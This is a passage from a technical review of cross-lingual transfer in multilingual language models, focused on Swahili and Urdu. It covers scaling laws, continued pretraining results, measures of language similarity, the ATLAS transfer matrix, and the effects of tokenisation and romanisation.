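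One of these laws defines the model's effective amount of Swahili text as the Swahili text itself, plus the text of each important partner language multiplied by that language's weight, plus all remaining text multiplied by one shared weight. A weight of 0.1 would mean that ten tokens of the other language count as one token of Swahili. Repeated text counts for less with each pass, so repeating a small collection can add only a limited amount.

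The law predicted loss much better when it included text in other languages. In held-out multilingual runs, a version that used only the target language's text explained 70% of the variation in loss, and adding the other text raised this to 98%. It also matters which other languages are included. For language mixtures that were not used to fit the law, a version with a single shared weight explained 66% of the variation, while one with separate weights for three partner languages explained 82%. The researchers also scored pairs of languages, and those scores depend heavily on similarity and script.

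A second law deals with the number of languages directly:

L = L∞ + A·K^φ / N^α + B·K^ψ / D^β

- **L** is the loss in one of the languages, and **L∞** is the part of it that no amount of training can remove.
- **K** is the number of languages, **N** the number of parameters, and **D** the number of training tokens in that one language.
- **A** and **B** are constants that set the size of the two terms.
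- **α** and **β** are exponents for how fast the loss falls as the model and the text grow. (This α has nothing to do with the one in the sampling rule.)
- **φ** and **ψ** are exponents for the effect of adding languages.

The first fraction is the loss due to limited capacity and the second is the loss due to limited text. Longpre and colleagues estimated φ at 0.11 and ψ at −0.04. Because φ is positive, the capacity term grows as more languages are added, which is the curse of multilinguality. Because ψ is negative, the text term shrinks, which is positive transfer.

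To serve four times as many languages without making any of the original ones worse, a developer needs a model 1.4 times as large and 2.74 times as many tokens in total. The capacity term rises by a factor of 4^0.11, or about 16%, and the larger model brings it back to its old value. The text term falls by about 5%, so the developer can use 32% less text per language before that term returns to its old value. Across four times as many languages, the total is 4 × 0.685, or 2.74 times the original number of tokens.

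For example, suppose a model with 2 billion parameters learns 10 languages from 20 billion tokens each. To learn 40 languages equally well, it would need 2.8 billion parameters and about 13.7 billion tokens per language. Training computation is proportional to the model's size multiplied by the total number of tokens, so it would rise to 1.4 × 2.74, or about 3.8, times the original amount. Training four separate 10-language models would take 4 times the original amount. By this law, training the languages together saves very little computing, but it requires about a third less text per language, which helps low-resource languages because they have little text.

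However, this second law assumes that every language has as much text as the developer wants, and it treats repeated text as new. Longpre and colleagues' collection has 770 million tokens of Swahili, so training on 13.7 billion would mean going through it about 18 times. Swahili and Urdu appeared only in the largest mixture, which had 50 languages, so the estimates of φ and ψ come mainly from languages with far more text. The real saving for Swahili could be larger or smaller.

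The drop that Conneau and colleagues saw fits the law reasonably well. They increased the number of languages from 7 to 100 but kept the model the same size, so nothing offset the growth in the capacity term.

### Starting from a multilingual model or from nothing

A team that cares only about Swahili can pretrain a new model on Swahili alone, or take a model already trained on many languages and train it further on Swahili. Longpre and colleagues compared the two approaches using models with 2 billion parameters. Their multilingual model had been trained on 420 languages, with English making up 5% of the training, Swahili 0.72% and Urdu 0.82%.

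The multilingual model performed better at first, but the model trained from scratch did better after between 144 and 283 billion tokens, depending on the language. Starting from the multilingual model is therefore better only when training will stop short of that range. The compute needed to reach the point where training from scratch becomes better rises faster than model size, roughly as the number of parameters to the power 1.65.

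At this size, a Swahili model has to draw on other languages. To reach even the lower figure, a developer would have to train on the collection's 770 million Swahili tokens nearly 190 times. The researchers' comparison doesn't account for repetition, and because a model learns less from each repetition, the real crossover for Swahili is probably even higher.

Smaller models need much less text, and there is enough Urdu to train them without other languages. For *DunbaaBERT*, Maab, Jamil and Schmitt (2026) pretrained models from scratch on 17 gigabytes of Urdu, about three times as much as in XLM-R's training data. They describe the results as highly competitive on tasks such as classifying news and detecting offensive language. Like mBERT, these models label text and don't write answers.

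### Continued pretraining in Swahili

In most recent work on Swahili and Urdu, developers take an openly available model trained mostly on English and train it further on raw text in the target language, a method called continued pretraining. The same trade-off remains on a smaller scale, because the new text can overwrite what the model learned earlier. Developers usually mix in some English to limit this loss.

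*Lugha-Llama* (Buzaaba, Wettig and colleagues, 2025) started from Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, whose 15 trillion tokens of training text were 8% non-English, and trained three versions of it on 10 billion more tokens each. The first version used a collection of text in 16 African languages plus English, French, Arabic and Portuguese. The other two replaced 40% of that text with English web pages, educational in one version and mathematical in the other. The table gives scores on multiple-choice questions about school and professional subjects and on mathematical word problems, both translated into Swahili by people.

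| Score | Swahili knowledge | English knowledge | Swahili maths | English maths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 34.6% | 61.4% | 8.8% | 16.0% |
| African collection | 38.4% | 65.4% | 9.6% | 11.2% |
| With English educational text | 39.2% | 66.6% | 9.2% | 13.2% |
| With English mathematical text | 39.0% | 65.8% | 11.2% | 15.2% |

Scores on the knowledge questions rose by about four points in Swahili and also rose in English. English maths scores fell, but adding mathematical text nearly restored them. The tests were small, with 500 knowledge questions and 250 maths problems per language, so most differences of a few points between the three versions could be due to chance. More strikingly, replacing 40% of the African collection with English did not visibly harm Swahili performance.

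The researchers wanted to know whether the English text helped because it was English or because it was good. They had GPT-4o translate a sample of the educational pages into Swahili, which gave them 190 million tokens, and ran four shorter experiments of 1 billion tokens each. Swahili text from the existing collection raised the Swahili knowledge score to 41.0%. Replacing 40% of it with English educational pages gave 42.6%. When they used the Swahili translations instead of the English pages, the score was 46.0%. (Translated pages alone gave 43.8%.)

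The Swahili translations did better than the English originals by 3.4 points, so the content of the pages seems to have mattered more than their language, and it was most useful in Swahili. Buzaaba and colleagues infer that the Swahili text available online is lower in quality as well as smaller in quantity. However, a gap of 3.4 points on 500 questions is suggestive at best. The questions also come from an American test, and pages from the English-speaking web may be unusually good preparation for it in any language.

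*AfriqueLLM* (Yu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) repeated the exercise on a larger scale, training several starting models on about 25 billion tokens that included 20 African languages. Swahili, English, French, Portuguese and Arabic each had about 1.07 billion tokens. The mixture also had about a billion tokens each of code and mathematics, and 324 million tokens of machine-translated text. The scores below are averages over tests that include reading comprehension, knowledge and mathematics.

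| Starting model | Swahili before | Swahili after | English before | English after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 52.4 | 54.1 | 59.1 | 56.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 48.7 | 55.0 | 68.1 | 60.6 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 66.8 | 66.3 | 76.9 | 71.2 |
| Qwen 3 8B | 47.3 | 68.2 | 78.1 | 78.7 |
| Qwen 3 14B | 58.7 | 73.0 | 83.4 | 79.9 |

Training five models on the same Swahili text raised their Swahili scores by between 0 and 21 points. Gemma 3 12B, which was already good at Swahili, gained nothing and lost almost 6 points in English. Qwen 3 8B went from the lowest Swahili score of the five to the second highest and lost nothing in English.

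The table is sorted by English score before training, from lowest to highest, and the Swahili scores after training follow the same order. The Swahili scores before training predict the outcome poorly. Yu and colleagues similarly conclude from their wider results that a starting model's general ability matters more than its familiarity with the languages. Five models from three families can't prove this, and other differences between the families may contribute. Still, we would expect this pattern if most of the ability comes from high-resource text and the Swahili text mainly lets the model use it in Swahili.

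Performance in a language depended on having training text in that language. The researchers adapted a newer model, Qwen 3.5 4B, to the 20 languages and tested it on five others, including Lingala and Luganda, which are Bantu languages like Swahili. The average score in those five was 32.3 before training and 32.0 after it. When the researchers added text in 30 more languages, including these five, the average rose to 48.6, and scores in the original 20 languages did not fall. Languages outside the training mixture did improve slightly in two of the earlier Qwen models, though, by 4.4 and 2.7 points. The researchers suggest that Lingala may have benefited from Swahili and other related languages.

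The code, mathematics and translations in the mixture mattered too. When Yu and colleagues trained Gemma 3 12B on ordinary text alone, its average score on African-language maths problems fell from 24.1 to 23.8 and its knowledge score from 48.2 to 46.7. With the full mixture, the scores were 30.9 and 48.5. Web text in these languages contains little mathematics, so a model trained only on that text may lose some of its mathematical ability.

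The same Llama model gained 4 to 5 points in English knowledge when Buzaaba and colleagues trained it, but lost an average of 7.5 points in English when Yu and colleagues did. The two teams used different tests, so the figures aren't strictly comparable. But Yu and colleagues also trained on two and a half times as much text, and their learning rate was five times as high, so each batch of text changed the model more. The loss in English seems to depend a good deal on such choices, as well as on the model.

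### Continued pretraining in Urdu

Several teams have adapted Llama 3.1 8B to Urdu. *Alif* (2025) relied on synthetic data, meaning examples that another language model wrote. The examples included reasoning in Urdu, translations between Urdu and English, and questions about local culture. Training cost less than $100, and *Alif* reports that its model does better on Urdu tasks than Meta's own instruction-following version of Llama 3.1 8B.

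Hassan, Ahmed and Awais (2026) relied more on raw text in *Qalb*. They continued pretraining on 1.97 billion tokens, then fine-tuned the model on the Alif project's instruction data. Their model averaged 90.3 on seven Urdu tasks, compared with 87.1 for Alif and 45.7 for Meta's version.

That is a gain of nearly 45 points, but it can't all be attributed to raw Urdu text. Alif started from the same base and scored only 3.2 points lower with the same instruction data. Much of the gain may therefore come from fine-tuning, which teaches the model to follow instructions in Urdu. Measuring how much would require a version of Qalb without the extra pretraining.

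*Instruction-Tuned Urdu LLMs* (2026) also combined the two steps and found a smaller improvement, from 50.7 to 65.3, with another language model marking the answers. Urdu linguists rated the adapted model 3.51 out of 5 and the original 2.61. The adapted model also beat Llama 3.3 70B, which has almost nine times as many parameters, in 8 of 14 subject areas. A version with only 3 billion parameters went from 38.8 to 61.2, close to the 70-billion-parameter model's 62.7. For Urdu, at least, modest training in the language could make up for a very large difference in size. All of these scores come from Urdu tests, so they don't measure what the models lost in English.

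## How far similarity between languages predicts transfer

A developer who wants a better Urdu or Swahili model has to decide which other languages to train on. Testing every candidate would be slow and expensive, so researchers have looked for properties of languages that predict which ones will help. Similarity to the target language is a fairly good predictor for close relatives such as Hindi and Urdu, but it is much less useful for Swahili.

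### How researchers measure similarity

Two languages can be alike in one way and different in another. Swahili has the same basic word order as English although the two are unrelated, while Urdu, a distant relative of English, puts the verb at the end.

URIEL is a database of such properties, and a tool called lang2vec turns each language's entry into vectors. Lauscher, Ravishankar and colleagues (2020), in *From Zero to Hero*, used five kinds:

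- **Syntax** covers grammatical properties, such as whether the subject comes before or after the verb.
- **Phonology** covers general properties of the sound system, such as the ratio of consonants to vowels.
- **Sound inventory** lists the classes of sound that the language has.
- **Family** lists the language families and branches to which it belongs.
- **Geography** gives its distance from fixed points on the Earth's surface.

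For each kind, the similarity of two languages is the cosine of the angle between their vectors:

cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (|a| × |b|)

The top of the fraction multiplies the two vectors entry by entry and adds up the results, and the bottom adjusts for their lengths. Suppose a syntax vector had only three yes-or-no entries: whether the subject comes before the verb, whether the object comes after the verb, and whether adjectives follow nouns. English would be (1, 1, 0), Swahili (1, 1, 1), and Hindi and Urdu both (1, 0, 0). English and Swahili would score 2 / (√2 × √3), or 0.82, English and Urdu would score 0.71, and Hindi and Urdu would score 1. The real vectors have many more entries, so these figures are only illustrative, but the example shows how Swahili can be closer to English than Urdu is on one measure and further away on another.

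None of the five measures covers vocabulary, but another measure compares how 40 basic words sound in the two languages. The word for water is *pānī* in both Hindi and Urdu, and *maji* in Swahili. Because this measure uses pronunciation, it places Hindi and Urdu close together even though their scripts differ.

### Predicting how well English examples will work

Lauscher and colleagues fine-tuned mBERT and the smaller version of XLM-R on English examples of five tasks, then tested them in other languages. On XNLI, XLM-R scored 84.3% in English. Its score was 6.1 points lower in French, 11.0 in Chinese, 14.2 in Hindi, 17.3 in Urdu and 20.2 in Swahili. Language family can't explain that order, since XLM-R did better in Chinese, which is unrelated to English, than in Hindi and Urdu, which are related to it.

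The table shows how strongly XLM-R's scores on three of the tasks correlated with each language's similarity to English and with the amount of pretraining text in that language. A correlation of 1 is a perfect straight-line relationship, and 0 is none. Part-of-speech tagging means labelling each word as a noun, a verb and so on.

| Correlation with XLM-R's scores | Part-of-speech tagging | XNLI | Question answering |
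|---|---|---|---|
| Syntax | 0.68 | 0.88 | 0.69 |
| Phonology | 0.81 | 0.29 | 0.85 |
| Family | 0.58 | 0.63 | 0.81 |
| Geography | 0.80 | 0.54 | 0.43 |
| Amount of text in the language | 0.54 | 0.70 | 0.81 |

Some of these figures are hard to interpret causally. Phonology has the highest correlation in two of the three columns, even though a model that only reads text has no obvious use for a familiar ratio of consonants to vowels. Each column covers at most 14 languages, and the measures overlap because languages close to English also tend to have more text, so phonology is probably a proxy for something else.

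Even so, the measures help predict transfer. Lauscher and colleagues fitted a simple formula to all the languages but one, used it to predict the score for the language left out, and repeated this for each language. For XLM-R on XNLI, the best formula gave almost equal weight to syntax and the amount of text, and its predictions were off by 2.0 points on average. Predictions for part-of-speech tagging were off by 11.0 points. LangRank, a tool from 2019, learns from past transfer results to rank candidate source languages for a given target language.

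Distance from English also predicted where a few labelled examples in the target language would help most. Ten labelled sentences raised XLM-R's average accuracy in part-of-speech tagging from 65.5% to 80.7%, and distant languages generally gained far more than close ones. On XNLI, a thousand labelled pairs, which the researchers estimated would cost about $10, raised the average only from 73.3% to 75.8%.

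### Comparing 65 source languages

That experiment used only English as the source, so it can't show whether another language would have been better. In *Make the Best of Cross-lingual Transfer*, de Vries, Wieling and Nissim (2022) fine-tuned XLM-R on part-of-speech tagging in 65 languages, one at a time, and tested each model in 105. Accuracy averaged 94.1% when the source and target were the same language and 57.4% when they differed.

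They then estimated how much each property of a language pair contributed to accuracy, with the others held constant:

| Property of the pair | Effect on accuracy |
|---|---|
| Target language in XLM-R's pretraining text | +19.2 points |
| Vocabulary distance (largest compared with smallest) | −12.7 |
| Both languages in the pretraining text | +7.4 |
| Same language family | +6.8 |
| Source language in the pretraining text | +5.6 |
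| Same type of writing system | +3.6 |
| Same writing system | +1.4 |
| Same order of subject, verb and object | +1.3 |

One can rank sources for a target by adding up these effects. For Urdu, Hindi and English tie on most rows. XLM-R learned both, both belong to the Indo-European family, and neither shares Urdu's script or type of script. Hindi gets 1.3 points for word order, and the rest of its advantage comes from vocabulary. If Hindi's vocabulary distance from Urdu were 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1, and that of English 0.9, Hindi's predicted lead would be 1.3 + 12.7 × 0.7, or 10.2 points. (The two distances are invented for the example.)

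The same sum gives the candidates for Swahili similar scores. English, French and Indonesian all get points for the Latin alphabet and word order, and none for family. They could differ only on vocabulary, and none has basic vocabulary close to Swahili's. So the formula gives the Tanzanian clinic little reason to choose between English and French examples. Swahili was not among the 105 test languages, so there is no actual result to check this prediction against.

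Among the 65 source languages De Vries and colleagues tested, Hindi was the best for Urdu, and Urdu was the best for Hindi. They found ten other pairs like this, most of them close relatives, such as Estonian and Finnish or Croatian and Serbian. Chinese and Japanese were also each other's best source, though they belong to separate families.

Outside such pairs, similarity was a weaker guide. Romanian was the best source on average, at 67.2%, and English came 19th, at 62.4%. These averages favour Indo-European sources because so many of the test languages are Indo-European. But for 23 of the 30 language families and branches that de Vries and colleagues examined, the best source came from a different family.

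A close relative can also be a poor source. Marathi is related to Hindi and Urdu, and XLM-R was pretrained on it, yet it transferred badly to every other language, probably because it had fewer than 200 labelled training sentences. Sanskrit also transferred badly, probably because its labelled sentences were mostly in Latin letters while the Sanskrit in XLM-R's pretraining text was in Devanagari. A related language seems to help only if there are enough labelled examples and the model was pretrained on the language in the same script as those examples.

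The choice of source language also has limited influence. The properties in the table explained 47% of the variation in accuracy. The target language accounted for more than three times as much of the remaining variation as the source did. A developer can choose the source, but the result depends mostly on how well the model handles the target.

### The ATLAS transfer matrix

Pretraining raises the question in a different form, because the source text takes up training time and capacity. For ATLAS, Longpre and colleagues trained models with 2 billion parameters on one language alone and on two languages in equal parts. They then compared how much training the two kinds of model needed to predict the target language equally well. Their formula for the transfer score simplifies to:

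score = 2 − T / 42 billion

The single-language model trains on 42 billion tokens of the target language. T is the total number of tokens, half in each language, that the two-language model needs to reach the same loss. For example:

- If T is 84 billion, the score is 0. The two-language model has also used 42 billion tokens of the target language, so the source text has neither helped nor hurt.
- If T is 63 billion, the score is 0.5. The model has needed only 31.5 billion tokens of the target language, so the source text has saved a quarter of them.
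- If T is 126 billion, the score is −1. The model has needed 63 billion tokens of the target language, half as many again as the single-language model.

A negative score therefore means interference. The model still learns the target language, but more slowly than it would have from the same target text alone.

Most of the scores are negative. Pairs of languages that share a script average −0.23, and other pairs average −0.39. The two-language model needs about 94 billion tokens when the languages share a script and 100 billion when they don't, compared with 84 billion if the languages had no effect on each other. Sharing a language family also raised the score, but by less than sharing a script. Interference was weaker in larger models.

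These figures fit Chang and colleagues' finding that text in other languages starts to hurt once a language has enough text of its own. Forty-two billion tokens is about 55 times the amount of Swahili in Longpre and colleagues' collection. A negative score means that a token of English is a poor substitute for a token of fresh Swahili, but adding English may still help a developer who has run out of Swahili.

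In the main version of the matrix, English is among the five best source languages for 19 of the 30 target languages, French for 16, Spanish for 13 and Hebrew for 11. In a summary for general readers, Longpre and colleagues suggest that English, French and Spanish do well because of the quality, variety and quantity of their web text. If so, these three rank high more because of their text than because they resemble the target languages.

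A language can also rank high as a source and still provide little benefit. English's highest score as a source for any of the 29 other languages is 0.1, and for many of them its score is about zero. Including English in pretraining usually does no harm, but it seldom helps much. The large positive scores come from close relatives, such as Portuguese and Spanish.

He, Benhaim and colleagues make a stronger claim in *Scaling Laws for Multilingual Language Models*. They group languages by family and find that the loss for each family depends only on its own share of the training text, not on which other languages make up the rest. If so, replacing French text with Russian would not affect performance in Swahili as long as Swahili's share stayed the same. The ATLAS scores vary too much between source languages to support a claim that strong, though many of them are estimates.

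Longpre and colleagues measured only 80 pairs directly according to the main text of their paper, or 90 according to its appendix. These pairs came from ten languages: English, Russian, Spanish, French, German, Portuguese, Chinese, Vietnamese, Japanese and Hindi. The full matrix covers 38 languages and about 1,400 pairs, and the researchers estimated the rest as follows:

1. They took a model already trained on 420 languages and trained it further on one language at a time.
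2. They recorded how each of these runs changed the model's loss in the other languages.
3. They fitted a statistical model that predicted the directly measured scores from those changes.
4. They used it to fill in the other pairs.

The predictions explained 85% of the variation among measured language pairs held back as a test. That is a good result, but the test pairs came from the same ten languages as the other pairs, and all ten have far more text than Swahili or Urdu.

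### Transfer is often one-sided

Similarity between two languages is the same in both directions, but transfer can be stronger in one than in the other. The table gives transfer scores from the ATLAS matrix each way. The scores for English with Chinese, Chinese with Japanese and Spanish with Portuguese were measured directly, and the others are estimates.

| Languages | First as source, second as target | Second as source, first as target |
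|---|---|---|
| Spanish, Portuguese | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Indonesian, Malay | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Norwegian, Swedish | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Hebrew, Arabic | 0.2 | 0.0 |
| Chinese, Japanese | −0.1 | −0.6 |
| English, Chinese | −1.0 | −0.1 |
| English, Swahili | −0.7 | 0.0 |
| English, Urdu | −1.0 | −0.1 |

Languages that share both a family and a script tend to help each other about equally. For other pairs, the score in one direction poorly predicts the score in the other. Across the whole matrix, the correlation between the two directions is −0.11, which is close to zero.

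Differences in the amount and kind of text could explain some of this asymmetry. Malkin, Limisiewicz and Stanovsky (2022) tried to remove those differences in *A Balanced Data Approach for Evaluating Cross-Lingual Transfer* by taking 10 million characters of Wikipedia in each of 22 languages and pretraining a small model on each pair. The asymmetry remained. Adding Finnish raised the score for predicting German words by 51%, but adding German lowered the Finnish score by 24%.

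Malkin and colleagues use "donors" for languages that tend to help others and "recipients" for languages that tend to gain from others. Japanese, Telugu, Finnish and Russian were among the strongest donors, and Hindi, German and Hungarian among the strongest recipients. Part of the pattern depended on how well the model learned each language alone, since those it predicted poorly tended to gain more from a partner and those it predicted well tended to be slightly better donors. English did not stand out as a donor when every language had the same amount of text, which supports the idea that its usual advantage comes from its data.

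Malkin and colleagues' results on similarity partly disagree with those of the other studies. Transfer was safer between languages that share a script. Adding the second language lowered the score by more than 10% in 4% of pairs with the same script and in 12% of pairs with different scripts. But the few very large gains also came from pairs with different scripts, and a shared family made no significant difference. The study had too few close relatives, however, to test whether a language like Hindi helps a language like Urdu. Twelve of its 22 languages are Indo-European, so more than nine in ten of the same-family pairs are combinations such as Irish and Nepali or Welsh and Hindi, whose common ancestor is thousands of years old.

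### Sources for Urdu and Swahili

Longpre and colleagues report that Urdu has strongly negative scores with every other language, but they don't specify whether Urdu is the source or the target. Their matrix covers both directions, with targets as rows and sources as columns, as the downloadable version, MIT's *ATLAS Cross-Lingual Transfer Matrix* (2026), confirms. As a target, Urdu scores between −0.4 and −1.3, averaging about −1.0 over the 29 other languages in the main version. As a source, it scores between −0.1 and −0.6, averaging about −0.25. Other languages therefore interfere with Urdu much more strongly than Urdu interferes with them.

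The best and worst sources for the two languages in the full matrix are:

| Target | Highest scores | Lowest scores |
|---|---|---|
| Swahili | French, Portuguese, Italian, Catalan, Indonesian and Malay (all about 0.0) | English and Hebrew (−0.7), Spanish (−0.6) |
| Urdu | Chinese, Pashto, Central Kurdish and Yoruba (−0.4) | Persian, Arabic, Marathi, Turkish and several others (−1.3) |

Every score in this table is an estimate, and several are hard to believe. Spanish and Portuguese are very similar and help each other more than any other pair in the matrix, yet Spanish appears to slow the learning of Swahili badly while Portuguese does no harm. Chinese scores well above Persian as a source for Urdu, although Persian is far closer to Urdu in descent, script and vocabulary. The statistical model was fitted to ten well-resourced languages and probably doesn't work well for Swahili and Urdu.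 It would be unwise to drop English from a Swahili training mixture, or add Chinese to an Urdu one, based on these scores.

The published matrix does not include Hindi, the most important candidate for helping a model learn Urdu, although Hindi is one of the ten languages that Longpre and colleagues measured directly. The matrix therefore can't show whether Hindi text helps. The case for Hindi is that it is closely related to Urdu, ranked first among de Vries and colleagues' 65 source languages, and has a lot of text available. The ATLAS collection has 7.9 billion tokens of Hindi, about ten times as many as of Swahili. The main doubt is how much a model can benefit from the close relationship when the two languages share almost no written words.

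Swahili is by far the best-resourced Bantu language in the ATLAS collection, so it has no better-resourced relative to draw on. The 420-language model was trained on about three times as much Swahili as Kinyarwanda, and about ten times as much as Xhosa or Shona. Swahili is therefore more likely to help other Bantu languages than to be helped by them, which fits Yu and colleagues' suggestion that it helped with Lingala. A developer working on Swahili has to draw mainly on unrelated languages. Because these differ little in their similarity to Swahili, it is better to choose between them by the quality of the available text and whether it covers the knowledge the model will need.

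## Writing systems and the splitting of words

Hindi text can help a model learn Urdu only if some of the similarity between the two languages is preserved in writing. The model receives text as tokens, so this depends partly on the tokeniser, which developers build before training.

### How a tokeniser is built

The most common method, byte-pair encoding, starts with single characters, finds the pair of neighbouring pieces that occurs most often in a sample of text, and adds the joined pair to its vocabulary. It repeats this until the vocabulary reaches a size the developer has chosen.

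Suppose the sample contains *book* 200 times, *look* 100 times, *too* 50 times and *kitabu*, the Swahili word for book, 4 times. The program joins pieces in this order:

1. *o* and *o* make *oo* (350 occurrences).
2. *oo* and *k* make *ook* (300).
3. *b* and *ook* make *book* (200).
4. *l* and *ook* make *look* (100).
5. *t* and *oo* make *too* (50).

If the vocabulary has room for only five new pieces, each English word becomes a single token and *kitabu* remains six separate letters. This happens because Swahili words are rarer in the sample, not because they are harder to join. Developers can correct for this by including more Swahili in the sample, though this makes the tokeniser somewhat worse for English. XLM-R's tokeniser instead starts with a long list of candidate pieces and discards the least useful, but it also depends on frequency.

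Short fragments make learning harder. The token *book* has its own vector, which can represent its meaning. The letters of *kitabu* occur in thousands of other words, so the model's layers have to compute the meaning from the combination. Text split into short fragments also uses more of the tokens that a model can process at once, and costs more for users who pay by the token.

### One sentence in four languages

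Many tokenisers start from bytes instead of characters. In UTF-8, the usual way of storing text, a plain Latin letter takes one byte, an Urdu letter two, and a Hindi letter or vowel sign three. Before any merges, a byte-level tokeniser would produce one token for each byte in these sentences:

| Language | Sentence | Characters | Byte tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | The book is very good. | 22 | 22 |
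| Swahili | Kitabu ni kizuri sana. | 22 | 22 |
| Hindi | किताब बहुत अच्छी है। | 20 | 54 |
| Urdu | کتاب بہت اچھی ہے۔ | 17 | 31 |

The Hindi and Urdu sentences sound the same (*kitaab bahut achchhii hai*). Their word for book, *kitaab*, is the same Arabic loanword as Swahili *kitabu*, but the three spellings share no letters.

Merges shorten all four sequences, but by different amounts. *RomanSetu* (Husain, Dabre and colleagues, 2024) found that Llama 2's tokeniser used an average of 7.36 tokens per Hindi word in Devanagari and 2.98 in Latin letters. At those rates, the four-word Hindi sentence would take about 29 tokens in Devanagari and about 12 in Latin letters.

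Training a tokeniser on more Hindi doesn't necessarily remove the gap. Zhang, Jencks and colleagues (2026), in *One Form to Transfer Them All*, built one with 100,000 entries for just eight languages. On translations of the same documents, Hindi still took roughly three times as many tokens in its own script as in Latin letters. Urdu showed this gap in the training text but not in the translations.

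### Transfer between Hindi and Urdu in their own scripts

Hindi and Urdu share their grammar and everyday vocabulary but have almost no tokens in common, because their scripts differ. Comparing them is therefore close to a natural experiment on the effect of script. Early results suggested that script mattered little. *How multilingual is Multilingual BERT?* reports that mBERT labelled the parts of speech of Hindi words with 91% accuracy after learning the task from Urdu sentences alone.

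*Crosslingual Optimized Metric for Translation Assessment of Indian Languages* (2025) gives a more mixed result. Its models, which also started from a multilingual model, learned to judge translations from English into either Hindi or Urdu. On Urdu translations, the Hindi-trained model's scores correlated with human ratings almost as well as the Urdu-trained model's (0.39 against 0.40). On Hindi translations, the Urdu-trained model did clearly worse than the Hindi-trained one (0.48 against 0.58). Differences in the quality of the human ratings may explain part of this.

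Transfer looked much more fragile when Zhang and colleagues pretrained small models on Hindi and Urdu alone. They fine-tuned each model in one language and tested it in the other, on XNLI and on MASSIVE, a task in which the model infers from a short request what the user wants. They did this in the original scripts, in Latin letters, and in the International Phonetic Alphabet, which spells words by their sound.

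| Score from 0 to 1 | Original scripts | Latin letters | Phonetic alphabet |
|---|---|---|---|
| XNLI | 0.34 | 0.51 | 0.64 |
| MASSIVE | 0.03 | 0.04 | 0.40 |

With the original scripts, the models did no better than guessing on XNLI. This is surprising, since K and colleagues found that re-encoding English to remove every shared token lowered scores by only about a point. The models' design may be one reason. In the smallest size that Zhang and colleagues describe, about four fifths of the parameters are in tables with a separate entry for each token, and languages without common tokens can't share those entries. But the lack of shared tokens can't fully explain the result, because Tamil and Malayalam, which also have separate scripts, reached 0.68 on XNLI in their original scripts. These figures are the best results across both directions of transfer and several training settings, so they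 overstate typical performance.

### Writing both languages in one script

Most Indian scripts descend from a common ancestor, so a program can convert one into another by simple rules. *Exploiting Language Relatedness for Low Web-Resource Language Model Adaptation* (2021) reports that Indic languages converted this way share far more words with Hindi than with English. However, *Aksharantar* (2022) notes that the Arabic script does not map easily onto Devanagari. Researchers therefore tend to convert both Hindi and Urdu into Latin letters (romanisation).

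In their main experiment, Zhang and colleagues pretrained models on 21.7 billion words in Hindi, Urdu and six other languages, using the same three forms of writing. They then fine-tuned each model on labelled examples in all eight languages. The table gives scores out of 100 for the smallest and largest models.

| Task and model size | Original scripts | Latin letters | Phonetic alphabet |
|---|---|---|---|
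| Hindi XNLI, smallest | 64.5 | 69.7 | 68.1 |
| Hindi XNLI, largest | 76.6 | 79.0 | 78.8 |
| Urdu XNLI, smallest | 60.8 | 65.0 | 63.7 |
| Urdu XNLI, largest | 71.4 | 73.2 | 72.1 |
| Urdu MASSIVE, smallest | 63.3 | 73.7 | 71.6 |
| Urdu MASSIVE, largest | 79.9 | 82.7 | 82.5 |

Models trained on text in Latin letters scored highest, even though they trained on a third fewer tokens for the same text. The gains for Urdu were smaller in the largest model than in the smallest.

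Much of the gain from romanisation is more likely to have come from longer vocabulary pieces than from tokens shared between Hindi and Urdu. A vocabulary that covers only one script has room for longer pieces in every language. English gained 2.6 points on XNLI in the largest model, more than Urdu did, although romanisation leaves English text unchanged. Romanisation also did little to increase the overlap between Hindi and Urdu tokens. Urdu normally leaves out short vowels, so letter-by-letter conversion probably gives something like *ktab* where Hindi gives *kitaab*. The phonetic alphabet produced much more overlap between the two languages but slightly lower scores.

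The timing of romanisation matters a great deal. Romanising only the fine-tuning data seems to harm a model that has learned the original script but help one that hasn't. When Zhang and colleagues did this with their largest model, which they had pretrained on the original scripts, its Urdu score on MASSIVE fell from 79.9 to 53.2. The same late conversion helped GPT-2, an older model trained almost entirely on English, whose largest tested version rose from 0.4 to 14.3 on Urdu summarisation.

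### Urdu that people already type in Latin letters

In *RUBERT*, Khalid, Beg and Arshad (2021) collected about 54 million words of Roman Urdu (Urdu written in Latin letters) from Twitter and added Urdu text converted to Latin letters. They trained three models on this data for 10,000 steps each. The model that started from English BERT predicted 23% of hidden words correctly, compared with 11% for the one that started from mBERT and 2% for the one trained from scratch.

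They attribute the advantage of English BERT to the shared alphabet and to the many English words in Roman Urdu, such as *school*. But they replaced the model's entire vocabulary, so it's unclear how the model could have kept what it had learned about *school*. Ten thousand steps is also very little training for a model trained from scratch, and they did not test the models on any practical task.

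Roman Urdu has no standard spelling, so it is harder to convert to Urdu script than text romanised by a program. *Low-Resource Transliteration for Roman-Urdu and Urdu Using Transformer-Based Models* (2025) adapts a translation model to convert between the two in both directions, and reports that pretraining the model to predict hidden words helped it handle inconsistent spellings.

### Gains and losses in other languages

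The effect of late conversion also depends on the model's earlier training in other languages. In *When Being Unseen from mBERT is just the Beginning*, Muller, Anastasopoulos and colleagues (2020) romanised several languages and tested how well mBERT found names in them. The languages in the first four rows of the table were new to mBERT, so the researchers first trained the model further on raw text.

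| Score for finding names | Original script | Latin letters |
|---|---|---|
| Uyghur | 34.7 | 55.2 |
| Sorani Kurdish | 75.6 | 82.7 |
| Meadow Mari | 57.6 | 65.9 |
| Mingrelian | 68.4 | 62.6 |
| Arabic | 87.8 | 80.9 |
| Russian | 88.1 | 86.0 |
| Japanese | 61.5 | 55.6 |

Uyghur is related to Turkish but uses a Perso-Arabic script. Muller and colleagues converted it to match Turkish spelling, which let mBERT use what it had learned from Turkish. Mingrelian already shared a script with its relative Georgian, and romanising it removed that match. Urdu is more like Arabic in this table because mBERT had already learned Urdu in its own script, so converting it after pretraining would probably do harm.

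Llama 2 had seen very little text in Indian scripts. Husain and colleagues trained it further on about 500 million words in each of five Indian languages, once in the original scripts and once in Latin letters. The romanised version did as well or better on a range of tasks, including translation and writing headlines or summaries. But *Investigating Lexical Sharing in Multilingual Machine Translation for Indian Languages* (2023) reports that Hindi performance fell after script conversion, and suggests that translation models already handle differences in script fairly well.

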